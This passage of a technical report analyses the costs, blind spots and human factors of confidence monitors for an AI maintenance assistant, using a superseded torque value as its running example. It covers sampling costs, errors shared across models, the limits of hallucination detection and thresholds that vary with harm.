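Parallel requests can also miss the cache, because it may not be ready when all five arrive together. One compromise is to send the first request, wait for the model to start on it, and then send the other four.

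Rate limits may force the software to spread requests out. A five-answer monitor multiplies the plant's traffic by five as soon as someone switches it on. According to OpenAI, its API can return an error with the code "slow_down" when traffic rises too quickly. The software should then wait for the time given in the response or, if no time is given, wait longer after each failed attempt. The plant should switch the monitor on for a few technicians at a time so that traffic rises gradually.

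Spending limits can cause a worse problem. Since July, customers have been able to set a hard monthly cap, and the API rejects their requests once they reach it. If the plant had set its cap at twice its old bill, the five-answer monitor would use up the budget in about 12 days, and the assistant would stop along with the monitor. Running the extra requests in a separate project with its own cap would prevent this.

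The only measured delay among these methods is Pinocchio's 0.1 seconds. This probably covers just the model's own computation, since Hayes and colleagues put the time to evaluate 1,953 answers at "<30 minutes", which allows up to 0.9 seconds each. Even 0.9 seconds would be short compared with the 17 seconds the answer takes. Cui and colleagues describe their proxy model as suitable for real-time use because it needs only one answer, but they report no measured time.

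*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, the UQLM package's page, rates the delay from a judge as low to medium and the delay from scoring the claims in a long text as high to very high. For example, checking a maintenance report with 25 claims against five comparison reports takes 125 NLI comparisons. Writing the five extra reports and splitting the first one into claims adds more time.

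The plant can pay for faster answers. At its launch in July, OpenAI's Fast mode ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. In October the company released a service for short, structured answers from Luna, which it describes as ten times faster than its main interface. One request can contain up to 400 questions, so it could hold all 20 comparisons, but the plant would have to test how well Luna judges whether two answers agree.

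### How many answers are worth buying

Sampling more answers reduces the random error in a consistency score, but halving the error takes four times as many answers. If the model gives 85 newton metres 70% of the time, the share of 85s in a sample of five answers is typically off by about 20 percentage points. With 20 answers, it is typically off by about 10.

Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples on Qwen3-4B, the smallest of their four models. The AUROC of scores based on repeated answers generally rose with more samples. Self-reports averaged over several answers fluctuated and did not improve as steadily.

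Their main results show whether five requests are worth more than one. The table gives the AUROC of the full-distribution self-report, averaged over the three free-form question sets:

| Answering model | One request | Five requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The three open models gained 0.06 to 0.08 in AUROC, while GPT-5-mini gained nothing. Its average fell because its AUROC on CoQA dropped from 0.80 to 0.73, but it made fewer than 30 errors there, so the drop may be due to chance. GPT-5-mini gained about 0.03 with the two-candidate prompt. At Astra's prices, four more requests per question would cost the plant about $4,600 a day, so the plant should first check on its own labelled set that the extra requests help.

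Two answers may be enough if the score also uses self-reports. Going from two answers to eight raised the AUROC of Del and colleagues' combined score by only 0.008 on engineering questions, and the six extra answers would cost the plant $6,900 a day. On the hardest questions, extra answers can bring no benefit, as Hayes and colleagues found with semantic entropy. Forty answers from Astra would add $4.49 to the cost of each question, nearly half the price of an engineer's review.

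### Stopping early

All of these tests compared fixed numbers of answers. The software could instead request two answers, then three more only if the first two disagree. If the first two agree on 85% of the plant's questions, the software needs an average of 2.45 answers per question, and the extra cost falls from $4,600 to about $1,670 a day.

Releasing an answer after two agree misses more errors than requiring all five to agree. Suppose the model gives a torque of 85, 95 or 65 with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and only 65 is right. Two answers agree on a wrong torque 53% of the time and five do so 17% of the time, so a plant using the two-answer rule would release a wrong torque about three times as often.

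Another rule saves less but still holds every question that comparing all five answers would hold. If the plant holds every question on which the five answers aren't unanimous, the software can stop at the first disagreement, because further answers can't change the decision. For the torque question, this takes 3.1 answers on average. Routine questions still need all five, and the software has to send the requests one after another, so technicians who ask routine questions wait longest.

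### Ways to spend less

The plant can get a cheap score for every answer and pay for an expensive score only when the cheap one is inconclusive. For example, it could collect a self-report for every answer, release the highest-scoring answers, hold the lowest, and request four more answers to each question in the middle 20%. The self-reports would cost $40 a day and the extra answers $920, for a total of $960.

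The real cost would probably be higher, because models tend to reason longer about hard questions. If the doubtful questions use 4,500 reasoning tokens instead of 1,500, each answer costs $0.265 and the second stage costs $2,120 a day. The staged design also misses errors with high self-reports. If 100 of the 500 daily errors have high self-reports, the software releases them without requesting the extra answers. The second score also needs its own threshold, set on labelled answers from the doubtful range, where errors are more common than in the plant's answers as a whole.

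Sampling from a smaller model saves even more. Five Luna answers to every question cost $57.50 a day, and the software can check whether they agree with Astra's answer. But Luna's uncertainty may have little to do with Astra's. The scores that Hayes and colleagues computed from a small open model's answers did slightly worse than chance on hard questions. A smaller model may do better on routine questions that it can usually answer itself.

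The plant could also keep Astra but lower its reasoning effort for the extra answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max. If the low setting used 300 reasoning tokens, an extra answer would cost $0.055, less than half the usual price. The monitor would then measure the model's consistency at low effort, which may differ from its consistency at full effort, so the plant would have to test the score again.

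If only some requests are dangerous, the plant can limit the expensive score to them. With 1,000 torque questions a day, four extra answers for each would cost $460. Other answers would go unchecked, and the software would have to recognise every torque question. A rule that looks for the word "torque" would miss "How tight should these bolts be?"

Audits don't need immediate results, so they qualify for cheaper processing. On 17 November, OpenAI began offering a 30% discount on requests that can take up to two hours and 40% on those that can take up to eight. The discounts apply to both GPT-6.2 models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Luna, but not to GPT-6 Astra. Running five Luna answers for each of the day's questions overnight at the 40% discount would cost $34.50 instead of $57.50. However, these scores would come too late to stop a wrong answer.

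Cui and colleagues' proxy model replaces repeated sampling with a one-time expense. They generated 15 candidate answers for each prompt and kept ten, so 100 prompts take 1,500 requests, or about $170 at Astra's prices. AUROC levelled off after about 50 prompts, which would cost half as much. After this initial sampling, scoring needs only the plant's own hardware, but the method's AUROC is modest, so missed errors and unnecessary reviews could easily cost more than the method saves in API charges.

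### Labels and reviews

The plant's engineers cost far more than the computing. The table gives rough first-year costs at $10 per graded or reviewed answer:

| Item | Basis | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of held answers | 2,300 a day | $8.4 million |
| Four extra Astra answers per question | $4,600 a day | $1.7 million |
| Random audits | 50 a day | $182,500 |
| New tests for three model changes | 3,000 answers | $30,000 |
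| Initial labelled set | 2,000 answers | $20,000 |
| GPU for a trained scorer | $48 a day | $17,500 |
| One self-report per question | $40 a day | $14,600 |

The quality of the ranking therefore matters more than the price of the score. If a worse monitor holds one more right answer in every hundred, the engineers have 95 more reviews a day, which cost $950. Generating five answers costs $4,560 a day more than a single self-report. This is worth it if it saves at least 456 reviews or prevents at least 23 released errors a day, which the plant can check on its labelled set.

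Labelling also accounts for most of the cost of training a scorer. Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio in two to three hours on four GPUs, which would cost at most $24 at $2 per GPU-hour. The plant would need to grade roughly 19,000 answers to find 950 errors, which would cost $190,000. Recalibrating an existing scorer takes far fewer labels, and even 1,000 would cost $10,000.

Estimated savings depend heavily on the assumed price of a review. In a simulated financial service, Hayes and colleagues assume that a senior analyst's review costs $50, a junior analyst's $20 and an automated reply $0.50. Routing 1,930 questions by Pinocchio's score lowers the cost from $96,500 to $60,244 but sends 27 wrong answers automatically. The saving disappears if those errors cost more than about $1,340 each.

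The scores in this simulation may also be unusually good, with an AUROC of 0.952 compared with 0.863 in the main test. The main test set has only about 900 answers from the simulation's nine benchmarks, so more than half of the simulation's 1,930 answers must have come from elsewhere. If some came from the training data, the simulation overstates the saving.

### When a monitor isn't worth it

A monitor saves money if its total cost per question is lower than that of both checking every answer and releasing every answer:

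$$c + hR + rE < \min(R,\; eE)$$

Here *c* is the computing cost, *h* the share of answers held, *r* the share of all answers that are both wrong and released, and *e* the assistant's error rate. *R* and *E* are again the costs of a review and of a released error. With five Astra answers, and a monitor that catches 80% of errors and holds 20% of right answers, the plant pays an average of $4.76 per question: $0.46 for computing, $2.30 for reviews and $2.00 for released errors. Either alternative costs $10. The monitor would save money until the computing cost reached $5.70, which leaves room for almost 50 extra Astra answers.

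A monitor no longer saves money if reviews or errors are cheap enough. A review may cost only $2 if a technician can confirm a figure in a minute by looking at the right manual page. With the same threshold, checking every answer is cheaper than using a five-answer monitor when a review costs less than about $3.20, and cheaper than using a self-report when it costs less than about $2.60. At $10 per review, releasing every answer unchecked is cheaper than using a self-report if a wrong answer costs less than about $58, and cheaper than using a five-answer monitor if it costs less than about $69. With a better threshold, the monitor would save money over a somewhat wider range of costs.

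Small companies may not have enough questions for the savings to cover the fixed costs. With 100 questions a day, a self-report monitor would save about $570 a day compared with checking every answer, but grading 50 released answers daily would cost $500. The company could audit fewer answers, but it would then take much longer to notice that the monitor had stopped working. Checking every answer is simpler and costs only slightly more.

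Switching to a better model may also be cheaper than adding a monitor. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so five Sol answers cost $0.115, the same as one answer from GPT-6 Astra. If Sol is wrong 5% of the time, the plant pays $43,000 a day for reviews and released errors when it uses the monitor. Astra without a monitor would be cheaper only if it was wrong less than 2.15% of the time. The plant can measure both error rates by grading the two models' answers to the same questions.

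The plant could also buy the better model and add a self-report for $40 a day. If Astra were wrong 2.15% of the time and its self-report was as good at catching errors as the monitor above, reviews and released errors would cost about $30,000 a day.

A monitor can also reduce the API bill by selecting which questions go to the expensive model. If Luna answered everything and the software passed the 30% of questions with the lowest self-reports to Astra, the plant would pay about $357 a day instead of $1,150. But Luna would probably make more mistakes than Astra, and the software would not pass on the ones with high self-reports.

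## Wrong answers that receive high confidence

At its current threshold, the plant's monitor holds 400 of the assistant's 500 daily mistakes and releases the other 100. Some of those 100 score just above the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would catch them. Others score close to 1, so the plant could catch them only by holding nearly every answer.

A confidence score measures uncertainty that shows in the model's output, such as different answers to the same question or a low self-rating. If the model gives a wrong figure and its output shows no uncertainty, the figure can receive a high score.

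### A superseded torque value

Suppose the pump's manufacturer originally specified a torque of 85 newton metres for the coupling bolts, with dry threads. It later switched to lubricated threads and lowered the torque to 65. The plant uses lubricated bolts, but the old specification page is still in the folder that the assistant searches, and the software puts that page in the prompt. The model copies 85 from the page in all five responses, so the semantic entropy is 0 and the consistency score is 1.0.

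Other scores would probably fail too. The model might rate its answer at 0.97 because the page clearly states 85. A judge given the same page will find that the answer matches, and a second model will copy the same figure, even if another company made it. A trained scorer was probably trained on many correct answers copied from manuals and few copied from withdrawn pages. Rewording the question helps only if the software then retrieves a different page.

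Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by whether repeated answers agree and whether the model gave its tokens a high probability:

| | Answers vary | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Consistency scores and judges can catch the error | Only a judge with different training can |
| Low token probability | All three types of score can | Token probabilities and judges can |

The torque error belongs in the top right cell. A plant that has no log-probabilities and relies on a consistency score cannot detect any error in the right-hand column.

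Chauhan also tested 15 scores on 500 questions that have no answer. Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash made up confident answers to 88% to 93% of them. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 0.53. Chauhan recommends that the software filter out unanswerable questions before scoring. Newer models may decline more of these questions, but the remedy doesn't depend on that. The plant could check each pump number against its equipment list and refuse questions about pumps it doesn't own.

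### Why a model repeats a mistake

A model may also learn a falsehood in training because many web pages repeat it. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) examined whether errors persist when the prompt changes. Most errors on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA persisted, while far more of the errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, looked like random guesses. A widely copied torque chart for standard bolts could cause the same kind of persistent error at the plant whenever the right manual page is missing.

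A model can also misread a question the same way every time. If it takes "coupling bolts" to mean the flange bolts, it may return the correct torque for those bolts five times.

Post-training is another cause. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after this stage on TruthfulQA. The share of questions on which all the repeated answers had the same meaning rose from 1.0% to 28.5%.

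In a different family of models, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers and to 4.0% after training on preferences. A third recipe ended at 0.5%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

Post-training can make a model give the right answer more reliably, so agreement isn't necessarily a fault. But when every answer to a question has the same meaning, right and wrong answers get the same consistency score, so the AUROC on those questions is 0.5. In Liu's main test, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 only reduced the share of questions on which all ten answers agreed from 40% to 38%. Current APIs have mostly removed control over temperature, but the plant has lost little by this on questions like these.

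### How often confident errors occur

*HACK* (2025) looked at wrong answers to questions that the model could answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found such errors and reported that existing remedies had limited effect on them.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed a much larger set of repeated answers. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. The table shows how often at least 80% of the answers to a GPQA Diamond question agreed, and how often the majority answer was wrong in those cases. Ding also ran a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers to each of 48 questions.

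| Model | At least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 36% |

GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the mini version but was no more accurate. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tested it got a confident wrong answer, even though they wrote their own prompts.

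These rates overstate the problem for the plant, whose questions are much easier. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the order of the multiple-choice options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions. The plant's torque questions are not multiple-choice, so option order cannot affect them. Some of the benchmark's answer keys may also be wrong.

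*The Detectability Gap* (2026) finds that wrong answers that repeat are harder to detect than wrong answers that vary. The same question can produce a repeated error in one model and a varying one in another. A new model could therefore make fewer mistakes overall but more high-confidence ones, so the plant should count high-confidence mistakes separately when it tests a replacement.

### Mistakes that models share

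Comparing answers from two companies' models catches an error only if the second model doesn't repeat it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

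Models' wrong answers can overlap more in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The true share of problems that every model fails may be lower, because a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by all 67.

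For the plant, the number of shared errors depends on the two models' error rates, *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation *ρ* between their errors:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}\sqrt{e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If each model is wrong on 5% of the 10,000 daily questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 25. Chen measured average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions. At a correlation of 0.4, both models are wrong on 215. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 130 of the first model's 500 errors would look as if the second model had confirmed them. The comparison is still a good monitor because it would expose the other 370.

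Choosing a model from another family may help less than choosing an accurate one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used probes of hidden states to measure how often two open models both accepted a false claim. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The effect on text answers could differ.

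Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without labels. The software asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "the torque is above 75" and "the torque is 75 or less". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Depending on the dataset and models, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers. It can't expose the superseded torque, because a model that answers from the old page would accept the first claim and reject the second.

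A second model can also reveal an error without answering the question. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a method in which the second model reads the first one's answer, and the software records the probability that the second model assigns to each token. Low probabilities are a warning that the answer may be wrong. On MMLU, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The plant could use an open model as the second model, so it wouldn't need log-probabilities from the API. But the answering models in the paper had at most 8 billion parameters, and a small open model may be poor at detecting a frontier model's mistakes.

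*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends treating agreement as weak evidence that an answer is right and disagreement as strong evidence that it needs checking. In its test system, the first wrongly accepted translation was found when a second model, tried only to save money, gave a different result.

### What training a model to predict its accuracy teaches it

Training can make a model's confidence much more accurate, but the improvement may not extend to confident errors. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to answer correctly. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test used topics left out of training.

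For each question, accuracy was the probability the original model assigned to the correct option. Output consistency measured how far the model concentrated its probability on one option, right or wrong. It was computed from the option probabilities with the same formula that turns semantic entropy into a confidence score.

Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives a wrong option a probability of 0.98, the right one 0.02, and the other two zero. Its accuracy is 0.02, but its consistency is 0.93. A trained confidence score that tracks accuracy would flag this error, but one that tracks consistency would miss it.

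Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, a probe of their hidden states reached 0.73. What the probe had learned depended on the subject, as these correlations for Qwen3.5-9B show:

| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

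The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from different specialties. In medicine, the model gave high confidence to many questions that it consistently got wrong by choosing the same option. Its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even where its true accuracy was close to zero. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

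Yax and colleagues argue that a model can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question, so this skill develops early and transfers. The model can learn where it tends to be wrong only from graded examples, and that knowledge applies mainly to similar questions. A false belief and a true one may produce the same internal signal.

If this holds more widely, trained confidence catches confident errors only on questions similar to the graded ones. On other questions, it works like a consistency score that needs one request instead of several, which is useful but wouldn't catch the superseded torque value. A provider that trains its model to report confidence probably hasn't graded many answers about this plant's pumps.

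The evidence is limited to small models that answered without reasoning. Pinocchio has no measure of how concentrated the model's answers are. It still worked on benchmarks left out of its training data, though that data included related ones. By contrast, a probe that Chauhan trained on Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.72 on that dataset but only 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. The plant should include known confident errors in its labelled set and report separately how many the monitor catches.

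### Why a detector needs examples of falsehood

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector trained only on true statements generally can't learn to tell whether a model produces false ones.

Karbasi and colleagues model each possible world as a set of true statements. The detector is given the collection of possible worlds but not which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each step, it outputs a verdict on whether the model produces anything false, and it succeeds if its verdicts eventually become correct and stay correct. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could identify the real world. Earlier work had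 shown that identifying the real world is impossible for most collections of worlds.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Imagine an endless list of torque statements, all of which the model produces. In one possible world they are all true, and in each of the others exactly one is false. If "the coupling bolts take 85 newton metres" hasn't appeared among the true statements, it may be the false one or may simply appear later. Some statements will always be missing, so the detector can never settle the matter. A single label marking 85 as false would settle it at once. (The paper's own example, in which each world contains the multiples of one whole number, doesn't work, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown eventually reveals the world. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

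Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is always possible in their setting if the detector is trained on labelled examples of both true and false statements. They assume that every statement is clearly true or false, that the training examples contain no mistakes and that computing power is unlimited. Real detection is harder in all these respects, so they expect the negative result to carry over.

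But the theorem also requires the detector to eventually stop making mistakes, while a monitor is useful if it ranks answers well enough to save money. Consistency scores often do that without any labelled falsehoods. So although the theorem rules out a guarantee, an imperfect score can still be useful. The positive result is limited too, because it doesn't specify how many labels the detector needs. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) adds that a trained detector will encounter new cases and make its own mistakes.

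Experts may not have to supply every false example. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026), which is about generating text rather than detecting errors, uses random samples as false examples when true statements are only a tiny part of what a learner might produce. The plant could similarly replace torque values with random numbers. However, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that a detector that does well on fabricated errors may do worse on the errors that real systems make. Withdrawn manual pages are a better source, because each figure that a later revision changed is a realistic false value that someone has already labelled.

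### Checks that don't depend on confidence

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends comparing answers with outside evidence as the most direct check on confident, consistent errors. The evidence has to be independent of whatever caused the mistake. Comparing the answer with the old page would confirm 85, but comparing the page's revision number with the plant's register of current documents would show that the page is obsolete.

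The software can also calculate roughly what the torque should be. Engineers often use the approximation

$$T = K F d$$

where *F* is the clamping force, *d* the bolt's diameter and *K* a factor that depends mainly on friction. For a 12-millimetre bolt and a force of 36,000 newtons, a typical *K* of 0.20 for dry threads gives 86 newton metres, and 0.15 for lubricated threads gives 65. Tightening the lubricated bolt to 85 would produce about 47,000 newtons, nearly a third more than intended.

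| Check | Result for the superseded 85 | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Figure matches the supplied page | Pass | Invented or miscopied figures |
| Page is the current revision | Hold | Figures from withdrawn pages |
| Pump and bolt in the answer match the request | Pass | Misread questions |
| Figure is close to the calculated torque | Hold, if the software knows the threads are lubricated | Figures that don't fit the design |
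| Figure is between 20 and 120 newton metres | Pass | Misplaced decimal points and wrong units |

Ordinary code can run all five checks once the model puts the pump, bolt, figure and source page in separate fields. Each check needs accurate records. If the register still listed the old page as current, 85 would pass. People can also craft inputs that shift a confidence score, which is another reason to use checks that don't rely on it.

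The plant should hold any answer that fails a check, whatever its confidence score. If the software instead averaged the five check results with a confidence score of 1.0, an answer that failed one check would still score 0.83, above the plant's original threshold of 0.80.

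## Using a monitor where errors can cause harm

A strict threshold holds back useful answers and gives reviewers more work, while a loose one releases more errors that could hurt someone. Hayes and colleagues put numbers on this trade-off in their medical simulation. Pinocchio scored 1,006 benchmark answers, of which 54.9% were right, and the software released those above a threshold. Converted from percentages, the approximate counts are:

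| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Right answers held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 594 | 115 | 73 |
| 0.7 | 433 | 45 | 164 |
| 0.8 | 342 | 26 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 272 | 11 | 291 |

At 0.9, the strictest threshold in the table, the software releases 27% of the answers, and 4.1% of those are wrong. It also withholds more than half of the right answers.

The simulation involved no patients or clinicians, and its costs were assumed. Hayes and colleagues call it illustrative and warn that the 90% accuracy they list for a medical resident is also assumed. Few of the questions resemble anything a patient would ask. They come from five general benchmarks that cover chemistry, graduate-level science, university subjects, expert academic questions and short facts.

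As in the main test, mixing easy and hard benchmarks probably made Pinocchio look better than it would in a clinic. Its AUROC was 0.898 in the simulation, but in the main test it ranged from only 0.63 to 0.77 when each of the five benchmarks was scored separately.

Hayes and colleagues report under the label "harm severity" that 26 of the 454 errors had confidence scores above 0.8 and 340 had scores below 0.5. These scores don't measure harm, so any of the 26 could be as minor as a wrong date or as serious as a wrong dose.

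### Errors that differ in severity

The plant's monitor releases 100 wrong answers a day, at an average cost of $200. Suppose 80 of them cost $20 each, 19 cost $300 each and one costs $12,700. That one error accounts for 64% of the $20,000 total. A second monitor might catch that error but release 120 others a day, 100 costing $20 each and 20 costing $300 each. Its released error rate would be higher, but its errors would cost only $8,000 a day.

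The plant can allow for this by applying its cost formula separately to each consequence, so that a more harmful error gets a stricter threshold. The consequence depends on what the technician does with the answer. A wrong torque value does little harm if the technician is choosing which wrench to buy, but it can ruin the pump if they are tightening the coupling. The software can often detect how the answer will be used, for example when the question comes from an open work order.

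If each review costs $10, the thresholds might look like this. The last column shows how many answers near the threshold the plant would have to grade, with no errors found, to be 95% confident that the error rate there is low enough.

| Use of the answer | Cost of an error | Threshold | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a part's description | $20 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Tightening a cover | $200 | 0.95 | 59 |
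| Tightening the pump coupling | $2,000 | 0.995 | 598 |
| Setting a relief valve | Possible injury | None: an engineer checks every answer | – |

Because such a formula needs calibrated probabilities, Mbacke and colleagues argue for estimating the probability of correctness directly. With many other scores, the software can only decide whether to withhold an answer. The formula also assigns a monetary value to every harm, so a plant following it would accept a rare death if skipping reviews saved enough money. The plant should instead set a fixed rule for answers that could injure someone.

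The software can also misjudge how much harm an error would cause. If it mistakes 2% of the plant's 1,000 daily torque questions for harmless ones, it applies the lenient threshold to 20 answers a day that could cause harm if wrong. It is safer to apply the strict threshold by default and the lenient one only to requests that the software recognises as harmless.

### Evidence from clinics

Studies of related medical systems give some idea of how an imperfect check performs on real cases. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced doctors read children's X-rays with and without help from an AI. The average number of missed fractures fell from 129 to 100 with the AI. It led the doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%.

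In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither trust nor review time measures whether the physicians caught more of the AI's mistakes.

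*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a language model that prepared patients' cases for specialists. The trial also checked whether physicians simply copied the model's output. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is some evidence against over-reliance in that setting, but the trial did not test a confidence score.

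### How people respond to a displayed score

People can learn to use confidence scores well. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly picked the most common colour in a brief animation of dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's displayed confidence was the only useful clue. Participants found out after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly.

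The share of wrong AI answers that participants accepted fell from 48% in the first ten trials to 18% in the last ten. With an overconfident AI, it fell from 62% to 19%, so people can correct for a score that is consistently too high. They struggled when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group failed to adapt.

The plant's technicians would find this much harder. In the experiment, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and the AI was wrong half the time. At the plant, a technician who reads 20 released answers a day would see a wrong one about every four days, and might never find out it was wrong.

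Other experiments found that scores changed what people accepted without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one by Zhang and colleagues, in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often but made no better decisions, because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. In another, by Rechkemmer and Yin, the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance more than the AI's stated confidence.

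Some results are more favourable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI assistance led to more accurate diagnoses with confidence scores than without them. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, however, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions when calibrated scores were adjusted for how people tend to misjudge probabilities.

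Confident wording in an answer can also lead people to disregard the score. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65% of answers that contained confident phrases. If the assistant writes "definitely 85 newton metres" beside a score of 0.70, some technicians will trust the wording over the score. The plant could tell the model to leave out such phrases, and could replace the numerical score with an instruction such as "check the manual before tightening".

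### What reviewers catch

Questions whose answers a monitor holds back are often hard for people too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini's. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the majority of people were right on 49.9%. People also did worse than the model on the questions where it was least confident, getting 28.4% right against its 37.7%.

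Choosing between the human and model answers by confidence raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, a gain the study was too small to detect reliably. Only 8.9% of questions had a wrong model answer and a correct human answer, and the confidence scores did not identify them.

Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy on the low-confidence questions to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

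These were laypeople, and an engineer with the right manual should do much better on a torque question. Still, the engineer should look up the torque before seeing the assistant's 85, because expertise doesn't fully protect against a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

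Experts can also rely too little on AI. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* usually kept their own diagnosis. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, but it also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust in an AI after seeing it make mistakes.

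False alarms make engineers more likely to dismiss warnings, and about five of every six answers in the plant's review queue are right. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine. If the engineers did the same, they would properly check only 17% of the held answers and find about 70 of the 400 errors in the queue. This estimate is pessimistic because the participants were busy with another task, while the engineers' job is to review.

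Rare errors are also easier to overlook. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Only 1.3% of the plant's released answers are wrong, so if the engineers missed 30% of those errors in an audit, they would estimate the error rate at 0.9%. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images. The plant could insert answers known to be wrong into both the queue and the audits, and measure how many the engineers find.

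### Runtime monitors in safety engineering

Safety engineers have long used monitors to supervise components that they can't fully verify. In the Simplex architecture, for example, a complex controller normally runs a machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, thoroughly tested controller before the machine reaches an unsafe state.

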